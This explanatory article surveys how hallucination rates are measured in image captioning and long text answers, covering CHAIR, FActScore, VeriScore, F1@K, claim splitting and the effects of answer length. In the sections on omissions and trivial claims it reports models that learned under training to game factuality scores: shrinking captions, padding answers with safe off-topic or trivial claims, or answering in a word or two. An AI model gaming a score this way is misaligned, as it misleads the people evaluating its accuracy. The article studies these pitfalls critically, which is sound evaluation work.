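The two rates can rank models in opposite orders. In the 2023 paper, 10.5% of the objects LLaVA mentioned were hallucinated, against 14.8% for mPLUG-Owl. But 32.7% of LLaVA's captions had at least one hallucinated object, against 25.4% for mPLUG-Owl. LLaVA's captions were nearly twice as long, so each one had more chances to include a hallucinated object. Papers still report both rates, as *VCE* (2026) does for three open models.

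CHAIR checks only the objects on a fixed list, usually the 80 categories labeled in the COCO photograph collection. The list includes dogs and couches but not their colors, so CHAIR would find no error in "A brown dog sleeps on a red sofa" when the sofa is blue. Trees and clouds aren't on the list, so CHAIR would ignore the ones in the ski-slope example whether or not they were in the photograph. Annotators can label every object on a short list, so a judge is less likely to mistake a real but unlabeled object for a hallucination.

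Small changes to CHAIR can also affect the rates. Yu and colleagues used a version with 300 COCO images and eight prompts. The original finds objects by matching words, but they had ChatGPT extract them because it missed fewer objects and made fewer mistakes. They also left out responses that mention no listed object. Suppose 20 of 100 responses mention no listed object and another 12 mention one that is not in the image. The original CHAIR_S would be 12%, and theirs would be 12/80, or 15%.

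Their results include more reversals. LRV, a model whose developers limited the length of its responses, had a false object in 32.3% of them, against 38.1% for LLaVA-RLHF. But LRV was wrong in 22.3% of its mentions of listed objects, against 18.9% for LLaVA-RLHF.

False mentions made up 7.3% of GPT-4V's object mentions and 7.5% of RLHF-V's, and appeared in 13.6% and 12.2% of their responses, respectively. But GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per response. If that ratio also holds for the listed objects, GPT-4V made about twice as many false mentions but had only about a tenth more responses containing one, which is another sign that its errors cluster.

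Changing the unit and which errors are counted can make the same training look three times as effective. Yu and colleagues built RLHF-V from an earlier model, Muffin, and measured the improvement in several ways.

| What counts as hallucinated | Muffin | RLHF-V | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a false listed object | 50.5% | 12.2% | 76% |
| Mentions of listed objects that are false | 24.5% | 7.5% | 69% |
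| Responses in which annotators found an object error | 33.6% | 21.9% | 35% |
| Responses in which annotators found any error | 74.7% | 55.5% | 26% |

The first two rows come from the COCO images and the last two from the 146 prompts with human annotation, so both the test material and the measure differ. The third row is the 34.8% reduction in hallucination rate given for RLHF-V in the paper's abstract. Most of the responses that annotators read still had some kind of error.

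### Errors marked to the word

A rate per word doesn't depend on how many claims fit in a sentence or how many sentences a description has, but it requires someone to mark exactly which words are wrong. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has these marks for captions of 1,000 images, 200 each of film frames, posters, software screenshots, charts and natural scenes. Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote the captions, which average about 200 words. It had instructions to give facts that can be checked against the image, not mood or guesses about what happens next, so the captions should have few of the statements that GPT-4 "cannot judge" in the SHR test.

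Annotators from a professional company corrected the factual errors in each caption and otherwise kept its wording. A program then compared the two versions and marked the changed words as hallucinated. The annotators checked each other's work, and Wang and colleagues sent back any batch that scored below 97% in a final inspection. The company received 17 yuan for a caption with errors and 12 yuan for one without. The higher price was meant to reward careful checking, but it also gave annotators a reason to mark doubtful cases as errors.

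The errors per 100 words and the last column in the table are calculated from the paper's counts. For example, the 200 film captions have 613 errors in about 42,800 words, or 1.43 per 100 words.

| Images | Words per caption | Errors in all captions | Errors per 100 words | Captions with an error | Expected share if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film frames | 214 | 613 | 1.43 | 88% | 95% |
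| Posters | 257 | 576 | 1.12 | 90% | 94% |
| Software screenshots | 196 | 274 | 0.70 | 68% | 75% |
| Charts | 197 | 192 | 0.49 | 41% | 62% |
| Natural scenes | 148 | 69 | 0.23 | 26% | 29% |

Posters are the hardest images when measured by the share of captions with an error, at 90% compared with 88% for film frames, but that gap is only four captions. Film frames are clearly harder when measured by errors per word. The rankings differ because poster captions are 43 words longer on average, which gives each more room for at least one error.

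The last column shows the share of captions that would have an error if errors fell on captions at random. With an average of m errors per caption, that share is 1 − e^(−m). Film captions average 3.07 errors, which gives 95%. The actual share is lower for all five kinds of image, so errors are concentrated in some captions, most strongly for charts. Misreading one label or data series in a chart may make several of the caption's statements wrong, though the paper doesn't test this.

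A count of errors per response can hide progress when responses get longer. The responses that annotators corrected to train RLHF-V in 2023 averaged 2.65 errors in 64 words. The Gemini-3-Pro captions with errors average slightly more, 2.8, but they are about three times as long, so the errors are about a third as frequent per word. The comparison is rough, because the images and the annotators were different. Wang and colleagues also chose images that tend to cause hallucinations, so their rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday photographs.

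Marking words is hard for models. Wang and colleagues gave 14 of them the image and the caption and asked them to copy out the caption with tags around the hallucinated words. The main score is F1, which combines the model's precision P and recall R, counted in words:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model loses precision if it tags "red sofa" when only "red" is wrong, even though it has found the error. This makes the test stricter than one that checks only whether a sentence is correct.

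The highest F1 on the real errors was 0.13, from the open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, followed by Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview with 0.12. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, which probably wrote the captions, found only 10% of the wrong words in them. The models did best on misread text and poorly on the positions of objects, which were the most common kind of error.

Wang and colleagues also tested the models on planted errors. Gemini-3-Flash changed facts in the corrected captions, and GPT-5.2 looked for the changes without seeing the image. The researchers removed the errors that GPT-5.2 caught, since a reader could find them from the text alone, and had Gemini-3-Flash try again. Even after two rounds of this, most models found the planted errors much more easily than the real ones.

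| Model | F1 on real errors | F1 on planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Seed2.0-pro | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Mimo-v2-pro | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The last two models did badly on both kinds of error. The models' order was similar on the two, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would be the same order). Tests with planted errors may therefore be good enough for choosing between judges, but they greatly overstate how many real errors a judge will find. Newer models may do better.

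### Pooled and averaged ratios

Pooling the counts from several descriptions can give a different result from averaging the descriptions' rates, even when the labels are the same. Suppose a judge flags 4 of 10 sentences in one description and 0 of 2 in another. SHR would be the pooled rate, 4/12, or 33%. OPERA's HSR would be the average of the two descriptions' rates, (40% + 0%)/2, or 20%.

The gap depends on whether longer texts have higher rates. If s_i is the number of sentences in text i and r_i is its hallucination rate, then

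pooled rate = average rate + cov(s, r) / average length

Here cov(s, r) is the covariance, which is positive when longer texts tend to have higher rates. In the example it is 0.8 and the average length is 6 sentences, so the gap is 0.8/6, or 13 percentage points. If all texts had the same length, the two rates would be equal.

The choice between pooling and averaging can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model writes two descriptions of the same lengths, with 2 of 10 sentences wrong in one and 1 of 2 in the other. Its pooled rate is 3/12, or 25%, which is lower than the first model's 33%. But its average rate is (20% + 50%)/2, or 35%, which is higher than the first model's 20%. The pooled rate is useful for estimating how likely a randomly chosen sentence is to be wrong, and the average rate for estimating what to expect from a typical description.

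Papers don't always make clear which averaging method they use, but readers can sometimes infer it from the reported figures. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 0.16. These give an F1 of 0.155, but the reported F1 is 0.13. Wang and colleagues probably calculated F1 for each caption and then averaged the results.

If recall was averaged over captions, the result depends on how captions with no errors were scored, since calculating their recall would mean dividing by zero. About 37% of the captions had no errors. If these counted as zero, even a perfect model could reach only 0.63 on the real errors. That would explain some of the gap in recall between real and planted errors, but far from all of it.

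Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a larger discrepancy in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*. They had models answer questions about videos and cite the seconds of video or audio that support each statement. The overall score is coverage (the share of checkable sentences with a citation) multiplied by attribution (how well the citations support the facts). The table shows human annotation results for one of the two datasets, with only ten questions per model.

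| Model | Coverage | Attribution | Product of the two | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 57.1 | 32.5 | 18.6 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 45.0 | 23.4 | 10.5 | 21.8 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 59.7 | 24.8 | 14.8 | 16.3 |

This is probably because Wan and colleagues multiplied the two numbers for each response and then averaged the products. That method rewards a model that does well on both in the same responses. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking ties for first of the three models under their method but would come last if they had averaged each number first and then multiplied the averages.

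### Longer texts

The share of descriptions with at least one error would rise with length even if a model's error rate per claim stayed the same. At 3% per claim, 26% of descriptions with 10 claims would have an error, compared with 84% of those with 60 claims.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* uses the RAGTruth dataset. Language models summarized documents, answered questions about passages or turned data into text, and human annotators marked everything the source didn't support. The paper sorted the responses of Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model, into five equal groups by length. The share of responses with at least one hallucination was 27% in the shortest group and 85% in the longest.

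Length alone may explain the increase. If errors were independent and occurred at the same rate in every group, making responses six times as long would raise the share from 27% to 85%, since 1 − 0.73^6 is 0.85. If errors were clustered, the difference in length would have to be larger. The three tasks may also differ in length and difficulty, in which case the longest group may contain more responses from the hard task.

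Length still predicted flawed responses from this model better than any of the 46 uncertainty-estimation methods the paper tested. Given one flawed and one sound response, the flawed one was longer about 75% of the time. Within each fifth, where the lengths are similar, length was barely better than chance.

Some evidence suggests that models also make more errors per claim when they write more. Yu and colleagues trained RLHF-V on 1,200 long descriptions written by GPT-4V. RLHF-V then mentioned about 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of its responses with an object error rose from 21.9% to 45.2%. If errors were independent and the rate per object had stayed the same, the share would have risen only to about 36%. Yu and colleagues think the model learned to describe details that it couldn't see well enough.

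*Hal-Eval* (2024) found that all the models it tested hallucinated more in long responses, and that invented events increased the most. An invented event can include several false objects and actions. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* argues that hallucinations increase because the model relies more on what it has already written to keep a longer response coherent and complete, not because of length itself. If that is right, a long list of separate observations should contain fewer hallucinations than a long story about the picture.

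Comparing a model that writes briefly with one that writes at length isn't a fair test of accuracy. Evaluators usually try to correct for this by averaging results over several instructions. In *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, Wei, Wang and colleagues object that models write very different amounts in response to the same instruction, so the average still reflects length as well as accuracy. They found that instructions affect hallucination mainly by changing the length of the description.

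Their method, LeHaCE, compares models at the same length. The researchers give each model a range of instructions, plot its hallucination rate against the length of its descriptions, and fit a straight line:

hallucination rate = a + b × length

They then read off each model's rate at one chosen length. The slope b is a second result, which shows how quickly that rate rises as the model writes more.

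Suppose model A normally writes 50 words and has a rate of 12%, and model B normally writes 150 words and has a rate of 17%. Model A looks better. But suppose the fitted lines are 4% + 0.16% per word for A and 8% + 0.06% per word for B. At 100 words, A's rate is 20% and B's is 14%. Model A is better only for descriptions of fewer than 40 words. (All these numbers are invented.)

Wei and colleagues report that a straight line fits better than a curve and that LeHaCE gives more stable results than averaging over instructions. A straight line can hold only over a limited range, because no rate can exceed 100%. The meaning of the slope depends on the unit. If the rate is the share of captions with an error, the slope will be positive even for a model that is equally accurate throughout. If it is the share of mentioned objects that are false, a positive slope means longer descriptions are less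 accurate per object.

### Counting what is missing

A model can lower its hallucination rate by saying less. A caption with two correct claims and no false ones has a rate of 0%, while one with 27 correct claims and 3 false ones has a rate of 10%. Most readers would still learn more from the second. LeHaCE removes the advantage of being brief, but a model can still lower its rate by filling the same number of words with safe remarks.

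LRV, the model with short responses, mentioned a false object in fewer responses than most of the open models that Yu and colleagues tested, but its answers got the lowest score of the nine models for how informative they were. In Wan and colleagues' study, Gemini-2.5-Flash was more faithful to the videos than the larger Gemini-3-Pro, partly because it described them plainly, shot by shot. But Gemini-3-Pro answered more of the questions correctly (86% against 72% on one dataset and 60% against 58% on the other).

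The problem gets worse when researchers train a model on such a score. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes experiments in which a model wrote several captions for each image, a judge scored them, and training made the better-scoring captions more likely. When the judge gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10, hallucinations fell quickly, but the captions also became much shorter and left out more facts, especially when the judge saw only the image without another caption to compare. After that version of the training, the model's object-counting score on a separate captioning test fell from 44.1 to 31.1.

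The paper counts hallucinations and missing facts separately. Its test has 160 images with human-written captions. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview lists the differences between the human caption and the model's, and checks the model's extra or conflicting claims against the image. A claim counts as hallucinated only if the image contradicts it, so the model isn't penalized for correct details that the human left out. An important fact that appears only in the human caption counts as missing.

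*ClaimDiff-RL* also bases the training score on individual differences of this kind, graded at three levels of severity. Changing the penalty for severe errors moves the model between two kinds of failure.

| Penalties for minor, moderate and severe errors | Hallucinated claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

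The last version would rank best if only hallucinations were counted. Compared with the first, it has 0.86 fewer hallucinated claims per caption but 0.43 more omitted facts, so it avoids two hallucinations for each extra omission. It is the better choice unless an omission is more than twice as harmful as a hallucination.

Models can also avoid errors by being vague. Phrases such as "possibly" or "a cat or a dog" are hard to prove wrong, so *ClaimDiff-RL* lowers the score of captions that use them too often. Its judge also treats repetition as an error. When the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral score, because full marks would encourage captions that make no disputable claims.

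Missing facts are harder to count than false ones, because there is no limit to what a caption could have mentioned. When Gemini-3-Pro-Preview judged the same captions without the human versions, it found 0.44 missing facts per caption instead of 0.80. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview and GPT-5.2 also agreed less about which captions had the most missing facts (rank correlation of 0.33) than about which had the most hallucinations (0.54). A count of missing facts is therefore useful for comparing models under the same judge and reference captions, but it doesn't measure everything a caption leaves out.

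For text-only answers, researchers can count the supported claims. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* had two sizes of Llama-2 write long answers on topics from Wikipedia. The larger model had higher factual precision (42% against 37%) but made only about half as many claims. Its answers contained about 8 supported claims each, compared with 13 for the smaller model. The smaller model therefore scored higher on F1@32, which combines precision with progress toward a quota of 32 supported claims.

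## Splitting text-only answers into claims and checking them

Researchers who check long text-only answers usually count claims, because one sentence of a biography can make four or five of them. Suppose a model writes:

"Michael Collins was an American astronaut, born in New York in 1930. He flew on Apollo 11 in 1969. He was the bravest member of the crew."

Collins was actually born in Rome. A claim-level check of this biography has six steps:

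1. Split the text. A language model turns it into seven claims: Collins was American, he was an astronaut, he was born in New York, he was born in 1930, he flew on Apollo 11, Apollo 11 flew in 1969, and he was the bravest member of the crew.
2. Make each claim readable alone. "He flew on Apollo 11" becomes "The astronaut Michael Collins flew on Apollo 11". The name by itself wouldn't be enough, because a search for it also finds an Irish revolutionary leader born in 1890.
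3. Drop what nobody can check. The claim about bravery is an opinion, which leaves six claims.
4. Retrieve evidence for each claim, for example from Wikipedia or a web search.
5. Label each claim. A judge, usually another language model, finds that the evidence supports five claims but not the birth in New York.
6. Divide. Factual precision is 5/6, or 83%, so the claim-level hallucination rate is 17%.

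Small differences in the early steps would change the rate. If the opinion had stayed in and the judge had found no support for it, the rate would be 2/7, or 29%. If "born in New York in 1930" had stayed one claim, it would be 1/5, or 20%. If the search for the birth year had found only the Irish Collins, it would be 2/6, or 33%.

### How FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore work

Three well-known tools automate these steps. Min and colleagues built FActScore for biographies. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the approach to other topics with SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). Song, Kim and Iyyer then introduced *VERISCORE* (2024), which extracts only the claims it can check.

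| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Everything, one piece of information per claim | Everything, with nearly the same prompt as FActScore | Only events and states that a source could confirm |
| Make readable alone | No | In a separate rewriting step | During the split, using the neighboring sentences |
| Drop claims | Only in the human version, where annotators mark irrelevant facts | In a separate relevance check | During the split, which skips opinions, advice and fiction |
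| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google, with several rounds of queries | Up to ten Google results, with the claim as the query |
| Score | Factual precision | F1@K | F1@K |

A model's FActScore is the average factual precision of its answers. The definition assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Because claims are weighted equally, getting Collins's birthplace wrong lowers the score as much as getting his space mission wrong. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions.

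Min and colleagues first scored biographies of 183 people by hand. Freelancers corrected a language model's split of each biography into claims, and a second group compared the claims with Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Two people labeling the same biography agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the system that wrote it. The claims still included some opinions. In a sample of 30 PerplexityAI claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, five were subjective statements, often copied from Wikipedia itself.

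The automatic version retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each claim is true. A stricter variant also hides each word of the claim, tests how well the source text predicts it, and accepts only claims that pass both tests. Min and colleagues report an error of under 2%, measured as the gap between the automatic and human totals when the best variant is used for each system. The strict variant with a small Llama model as the judge was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. The simpler variant with ChatGPT as the judge was off by 0.8 points for PerplexityAI, but by 5.1 for InstructGPT and 6.8 for ChatGPT.

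A developer testing a new system can't know in advance which variant will be closer, so Min and colleagues recommend running both. ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately, but its totals were often worse because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. The Llama variant also rejected supported claims, and its two kinds of mistakes largely canceled out in the total.

VeriScore uses larger claims than FActScore. Song and colleagues define a verifiable claim as one event or state with the details needed to identify it, such as time and place. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is therefore a single claim, and one wrong detail makes the whole claim unsupported. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version of VeriScore, uses the same definition.

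To test the split, Song and colleagues showed three people the claims that VeriScore and SAFE had extracted from 120 texts. The raters preferred VeriScore's list in 334 of 360 comparisons. SAFE's lists included "3.2 is a number" and four overlapping claims about whether Longwood House is a museum and how good it is. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAFE because Song and colleagues left out its relevance check, which is meant to remove claims that aren't worth checking, to save time and money. They also say that this step removes some verifiable claims.

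People then labeled 320 of VeriScore's claims using the search results. The evidence supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 3%, and was inconclusive for the other 42%. VeriScore combines the last two groups into "unsupported", so most of the claims it counts against a model are unconfirmed rather than shown to be false.

Outside biographies, claims are often harder to confirm because they connect several facts. One example is the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A search could confirm both the victory and the reputation without confirming that one strengthened the other. A tool that split the sentence into those two facts would not check the connection.

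### F1@K: adding a target number of claims

F1@K, which SAFE introduced and VeriScore adopted, keeps a model from scoring well with one safe sentence, because it also requires a certain number of supported claims. For an answer with factual precision P and S supported claims, and a target of K supported claims:

R_K = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K)

An answer with no supported claims scores 0. VeriScore averages F1@K over all answers. (The formula for S in Song and colleagues' paper has an extra division by the number of claims, but their text makes clear that S is a count.)

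The Collins biography has five supported claims out of six. With a target of 20, its R_K is 5/20, or 0.25, and its F1@20 is 0.38. A longer biography with 20 supported claims out of 30 has a lower precision (67% instead of 83%) but an F1@20 of 0.80. With a target of 5, the Collins biography scores 0.91, while the longer one still scores 0.80.

The choice of K therefore determines how much F1@K rewards longer answers. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compared, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, uses the median number of supported claims instead. This median can't be higher than the median for all claims and is usually lower, so the same answers can get a higher F1@K with that paper's K.

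K also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies several times, each time setting K to the median from a different pool of models. Their untrained Llama model's F1@K was 0.442 with a K of 5 and 0.331 with a K of 29.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favors long answers. In their results, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 averaged 56.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the November version averaged 43.5. They attribute the drop to the November version writing about 9 sentences per answer instead of 16. A user who wanted a short answer might have preferred the November version.

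### One sentence split four ways

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tested how much the splitting method matters. One of their examples is a sentence in which GPT-4 wrote that the mathematician John Nash had a talent for mathematics from a young age and that in 1948 he received bachelor's and master's degrees in the subject from the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University.

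A prompt from WiCE, a dataset for checking claims in Wikipedia, splits this sentence into four claims. Each degree gets one claim that includes the subject, the university and the year. FActScore's prompt produces nine claims that build on each other. For example, Nash earned two degrees in mathematics, he earned them from Carnegie, and he earned them from Carnegie in 1948. Only the last of the nine includes the year. Wanner and colleagues' own prompt also produces nine claims, but three include the year and only one includes where he earned the degrees. They got twelve claims when they split the sentence by hand.

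The table shows the hallucination rate for this sentence if it had a single wrong detail and the judge made no mistakes.

| Splitting method | Claims | Rate if the year is wrong | Rate if the university is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 4 | 2/4 = 50% | 2/4 = 50% |
| FActScore prompt | 9 | 1/9 = 11% | 3/9 = 33% |
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 9 | 3/9 = 33% | 1/9 = 11% |
| By hand | 12 | 2/12 = 17% | 2/12 = 17% |

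The two nine-claim splits disagree about which mistake is worse, so reporting the number of claims isn't enough to make two rates comparable.

These differences partly cancel out over many texts. Wanner and colleagues applied each method to 500 biographies from each of 12 models and checked the claims with the same automatic judge. Average factual precision ranged from 33.0% to 35.3% for the methods that prompt a language model to split the text, even though they produced between 20 and 44 claims per biography. A method based on a grammatical parser scored only 24.1%. In one case, it turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil", which a Wikipedia article is unlikely to support.

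A two-point gap is still enough to change the ranking of similar models. Alpaca 7B scored higher than Vicuna 7B with FActScore's prompt (36.9% against 35.2%) but slightly lower with the WiCE prompt (33.7% against 34.0%).

Wanner and colleagues compare splitting methods by counting how many of each method's claims the original sentence supports, and they prefer the method with the most. They also recommend deleting any claim the sentence doesn't support, since the splitting model may have made it up. Deleting those claims makes sense, but the count treats overlapping claims as separate, which is a weakness. FActScore's nine claims about Nash all follow from the sentence, so they get the same score as the nine from Wanner and colleagues' prompt, even though several of FActScore's claims repeat each other.

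### Trivial and repeated claims

Repetition is a bigger problem when a model learns to exploit it. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Mistral-7B, to write biographies full of statements that are true of almost anyone or that restate one safe fact. For example, a footballer's biography might say that he is a professional player, belongs to a squad, and plays in a league.

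They also built a filter, Core, that runs between the split and the check. It first gives each claim c a weight for how informative it is:

weight(c) = −log P(c, given statements that are true of everyone in the category)

For biographies, these statements include "this person exists" and "this person breathes". A claim with a 99% chance of being true of anyone has a weight of 0.01, while one with a 1% chance has a weight of 4.6. Among the sets of claims in which no claim implies another, Core then picks the one with the highest total weight. It also requires each claim to follow from the sentence it came from.

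| Biographies by Mistral-7B | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Trivial statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repeated statements | 78.0% | 21.9% |

Trivial biographies inflated SAFE scores just as easily, from 61.7% for normal biographies to 84.8%. Jiang and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write trivial biographies. These had a FActScore of 82.2%, far above the score for Mistral's normal biographies, but scored only 0.7% with Core.

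Core changes results for normal biographies by only about four points, but it may not be safe to use everywhere because it can make claims coarser. If it kept the most detailed of FActScore's claims about Nash, only two would remain, one about his early talent and one with both degrees, the university and the year. A wrong year would then give a hallucination rate of 50% instead of 11%.

### Claims that change meaning without their context

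The claim "She wrote for the school's newspaper" could be true of many people. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, measured how factual precision changes when a model rewrites such claims to make sense on their own. They split the 12 models' biographies into claims with the prompt from the earlier study. The claims' average factual precision was 33% before the rewriting and 46% after it.

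In a related test, rewriting changed the verdict on about 16% of the claims from unsupported to supported, and on about 3% the other way. Nearly half of the changes to "supported" involved replacing a pronoun. For example, the judge rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted the claim when "She" was replaced with "Susan Sarandon". FActScore's prompt names the subject of the biography, but apparently that doesn't always help.

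Adding context to a claim can also expose an error. The judge accepted the claim about the school newspaper, then rejected it once the rewritten version named Nikole Hannah-Jones and Wesleyan University. But the added context can itself be wrong. A model rewrote "He began his wrestling career" to include the wrestler's real name, but used someone else's name. The judge then rejected a true claim because of the added name.

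DnDScore tries to avoid this by giving the judge both versions and asking only whether the short one is true. With this method, the judge accepted the claim about the wrestler's career. Average precision under DnDScore ranged from 42% to 62%, depending on how the claims and their context were prepared. Including the original 33%, the hallucination rate for the same biographies could be anywhere from 38% to 67%. A higher precision isn't necessarily more accurate, since a judge that sees more context may also accept more false claims.

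### Five training methods under one test

An October 2026 study by Amatya and colleagues compares five factuality methods and shows how these choices affect the comparison. Two methods, FLAME and FactAlign, train on better and worse answers collected beforehand. In the other three, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH, the model writes answers during training and is rewarded for good ones.

The first step was to try to reproduce each paper's results in its own setup, and none reproduced in full. KnowRL's published improvement on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, did reappear, with accuracy rising from 2.0% to 5.7%. But this accuracy counts only the questions the model attempts. Out of 500 questions, the original model attempted about 449 and got 9 right, while the trained model attempted about 35 and got 2 right.

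Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the results on two sets of short questions and two sets of long answers, one of biographies and one of responses to general factual questions. They used VeriScore to check the long answers. The table shows the results for 490 biographies.

| Training method | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision after removing irrelevant claims |
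|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

Only FAITH had higher precision than the untrained model, because its answers were about three words long. It scored lowest on F1@K, which penalizes short answers.

The last column covers claims that are true but off topic. A model trained with FactGRPO was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. VeriScore counted "Garden designers design and plan gardens" as supported. The reply also scored high on factuality under FactGRPO's training reward, so the method can teach a model to pad its answers.

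For every method that still wrote long answers, using a language model to filter out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions. It also moved the untrained model from second place to fifth on biographies, although most of the gaps between models are too small to be significant. The true effect of irrelevant claims is probably smaller, because Amatya and colleagues found that human labels agreed with the filter on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

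Some of the variation comes from VeriScore itself. When run twice on the same answers, it returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. The untrained and trained models may therefore get slightly different scores even if their text is equally accurate.

The rule for answers with no claims had the largest effect. On general questions, FAITH's precision was 0.101 when such answers counted as zero and 0.781 when they were left out. Their ratio implies that only about one answer in eight contained any claims. FAITH appears to be the least accurate method by the first figure and the most accurate by the second, but neither figure is very informative about a model that usually answers in a word or two.

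### Wikipedia against web search

Amatya and colleagues also checked the biographies against passages from each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. For the untrained model, the average number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 5.5, and precision from 35% to 14%. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, and almost no others.

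FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model when claims were checked with web search, but above it when they were checked against Wikipedia. The Wikipedia difference was statistically significant for FactGRPO, so researchers who had used only Wikipedia could have reported that FactGRPO made the model more factual.

### The audit of 300 claims

To audit VeriScore's labels, Amatya and colleagues took 50 claims from each of the six models in the table. They chose equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so the agreement rates don't directly apply to a typical set of answers. Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 weren't claims at all. Elsewhere in the study, VeriScore extracted a bare song title, which isn't a claim either, and labeled it as supported.

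The two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims that both labeled for web support (kappa 0.50). Even where the annotators agreed, only 65% of VeriScore's rejections were correct, so part of any hallucination rate it produces comes from its own errors in assessing the evidence.

The audit can't measure how often the search itself fails. The researchers had to judge claims from the same kind of search results that VeriScore uses, without using their own knowledge or looking anything up. If a claim was true but didn't appear in the results, they were supposed to treat it as unsettled, which counted as unsupported. The share of false claims may therefore be even lower.

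### Do these choices matter more than training?

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the evidence source, K and the judge each matter more than the training method. This is right for the long answers of the four methods that still produced them. Among these methods, the largest effect on biography precision was a 7-point drop with KnowRL, while switching to Wikipedia changed precision by about 20 points. The conclusion is too strong for FAITH, which lowered precision on general questions from 62% to 10% under the standard scoring. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions about common misconceptions, FAITH and FactGRPO lowered accuracy by about 25 and 18 points, while changing the judge raised the untrained model's accuracy by 5 points.

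The study covers one model with 8 billion parameters and four English datasets. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and had to replace some components that the original researchers hadn't released. They also trained less, running 400 steps for FactGRPO, about a tenth of the original number. In the method's own paper, biography precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1% with the full training. If that result holds up, a training method can matter as much as the choice between Wikipedia and web search.

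## Whether a statement missing from the reference counts as hallucinated

When Amatya and colleagues switched from web search to Wikipedia, many claims were no longer supported, though plenty of them were probably still true. The unsupported claims counted against the model because the check applied the faithfulness criterion. Under the correctness criterion, only the false ones would have counted.

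### The two criteria as formulas

Valjakka and colleagues define each criterion as a yes-or-no label for a whole answer. Let a be the answer, R the reference and c any claim in the answer. The label is 1 ("hallucinated") if the answer meets the condition and 0 otherwise.

faithfulness label = 1 if, for at least one c in a, R does not support c

correctness label = 1 if, for at least one c in a, R contradicts c, or c is specific and false

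A claim is "specific" if it gives a name, date, number or other detail that someone could look up. Evidence that a claim is false can come from outside the reference.

One of the study's questions asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". A model replied that the river flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. The part about Victoria is true, but the reference doesn't mention it. The table shows the labels for a short version of this answer and for three invented answers.

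| Answer | Faithfulness label | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 0 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | 1 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Queensland | 1 | 1 |
| Sydney | 1 | 1 |

An accurate reference can't support a false claim, so any answer that is hallucinated under the correctness criterion is also hallucinated under the faithfulness criterion. The hallucination rate is therefore at least as high under faithfulness as under correctness. Most of the gap comes from true additions like the one about Victoria, and the rest from statements too vague to look up, which the correctness formula leaves out even if they are misleading.

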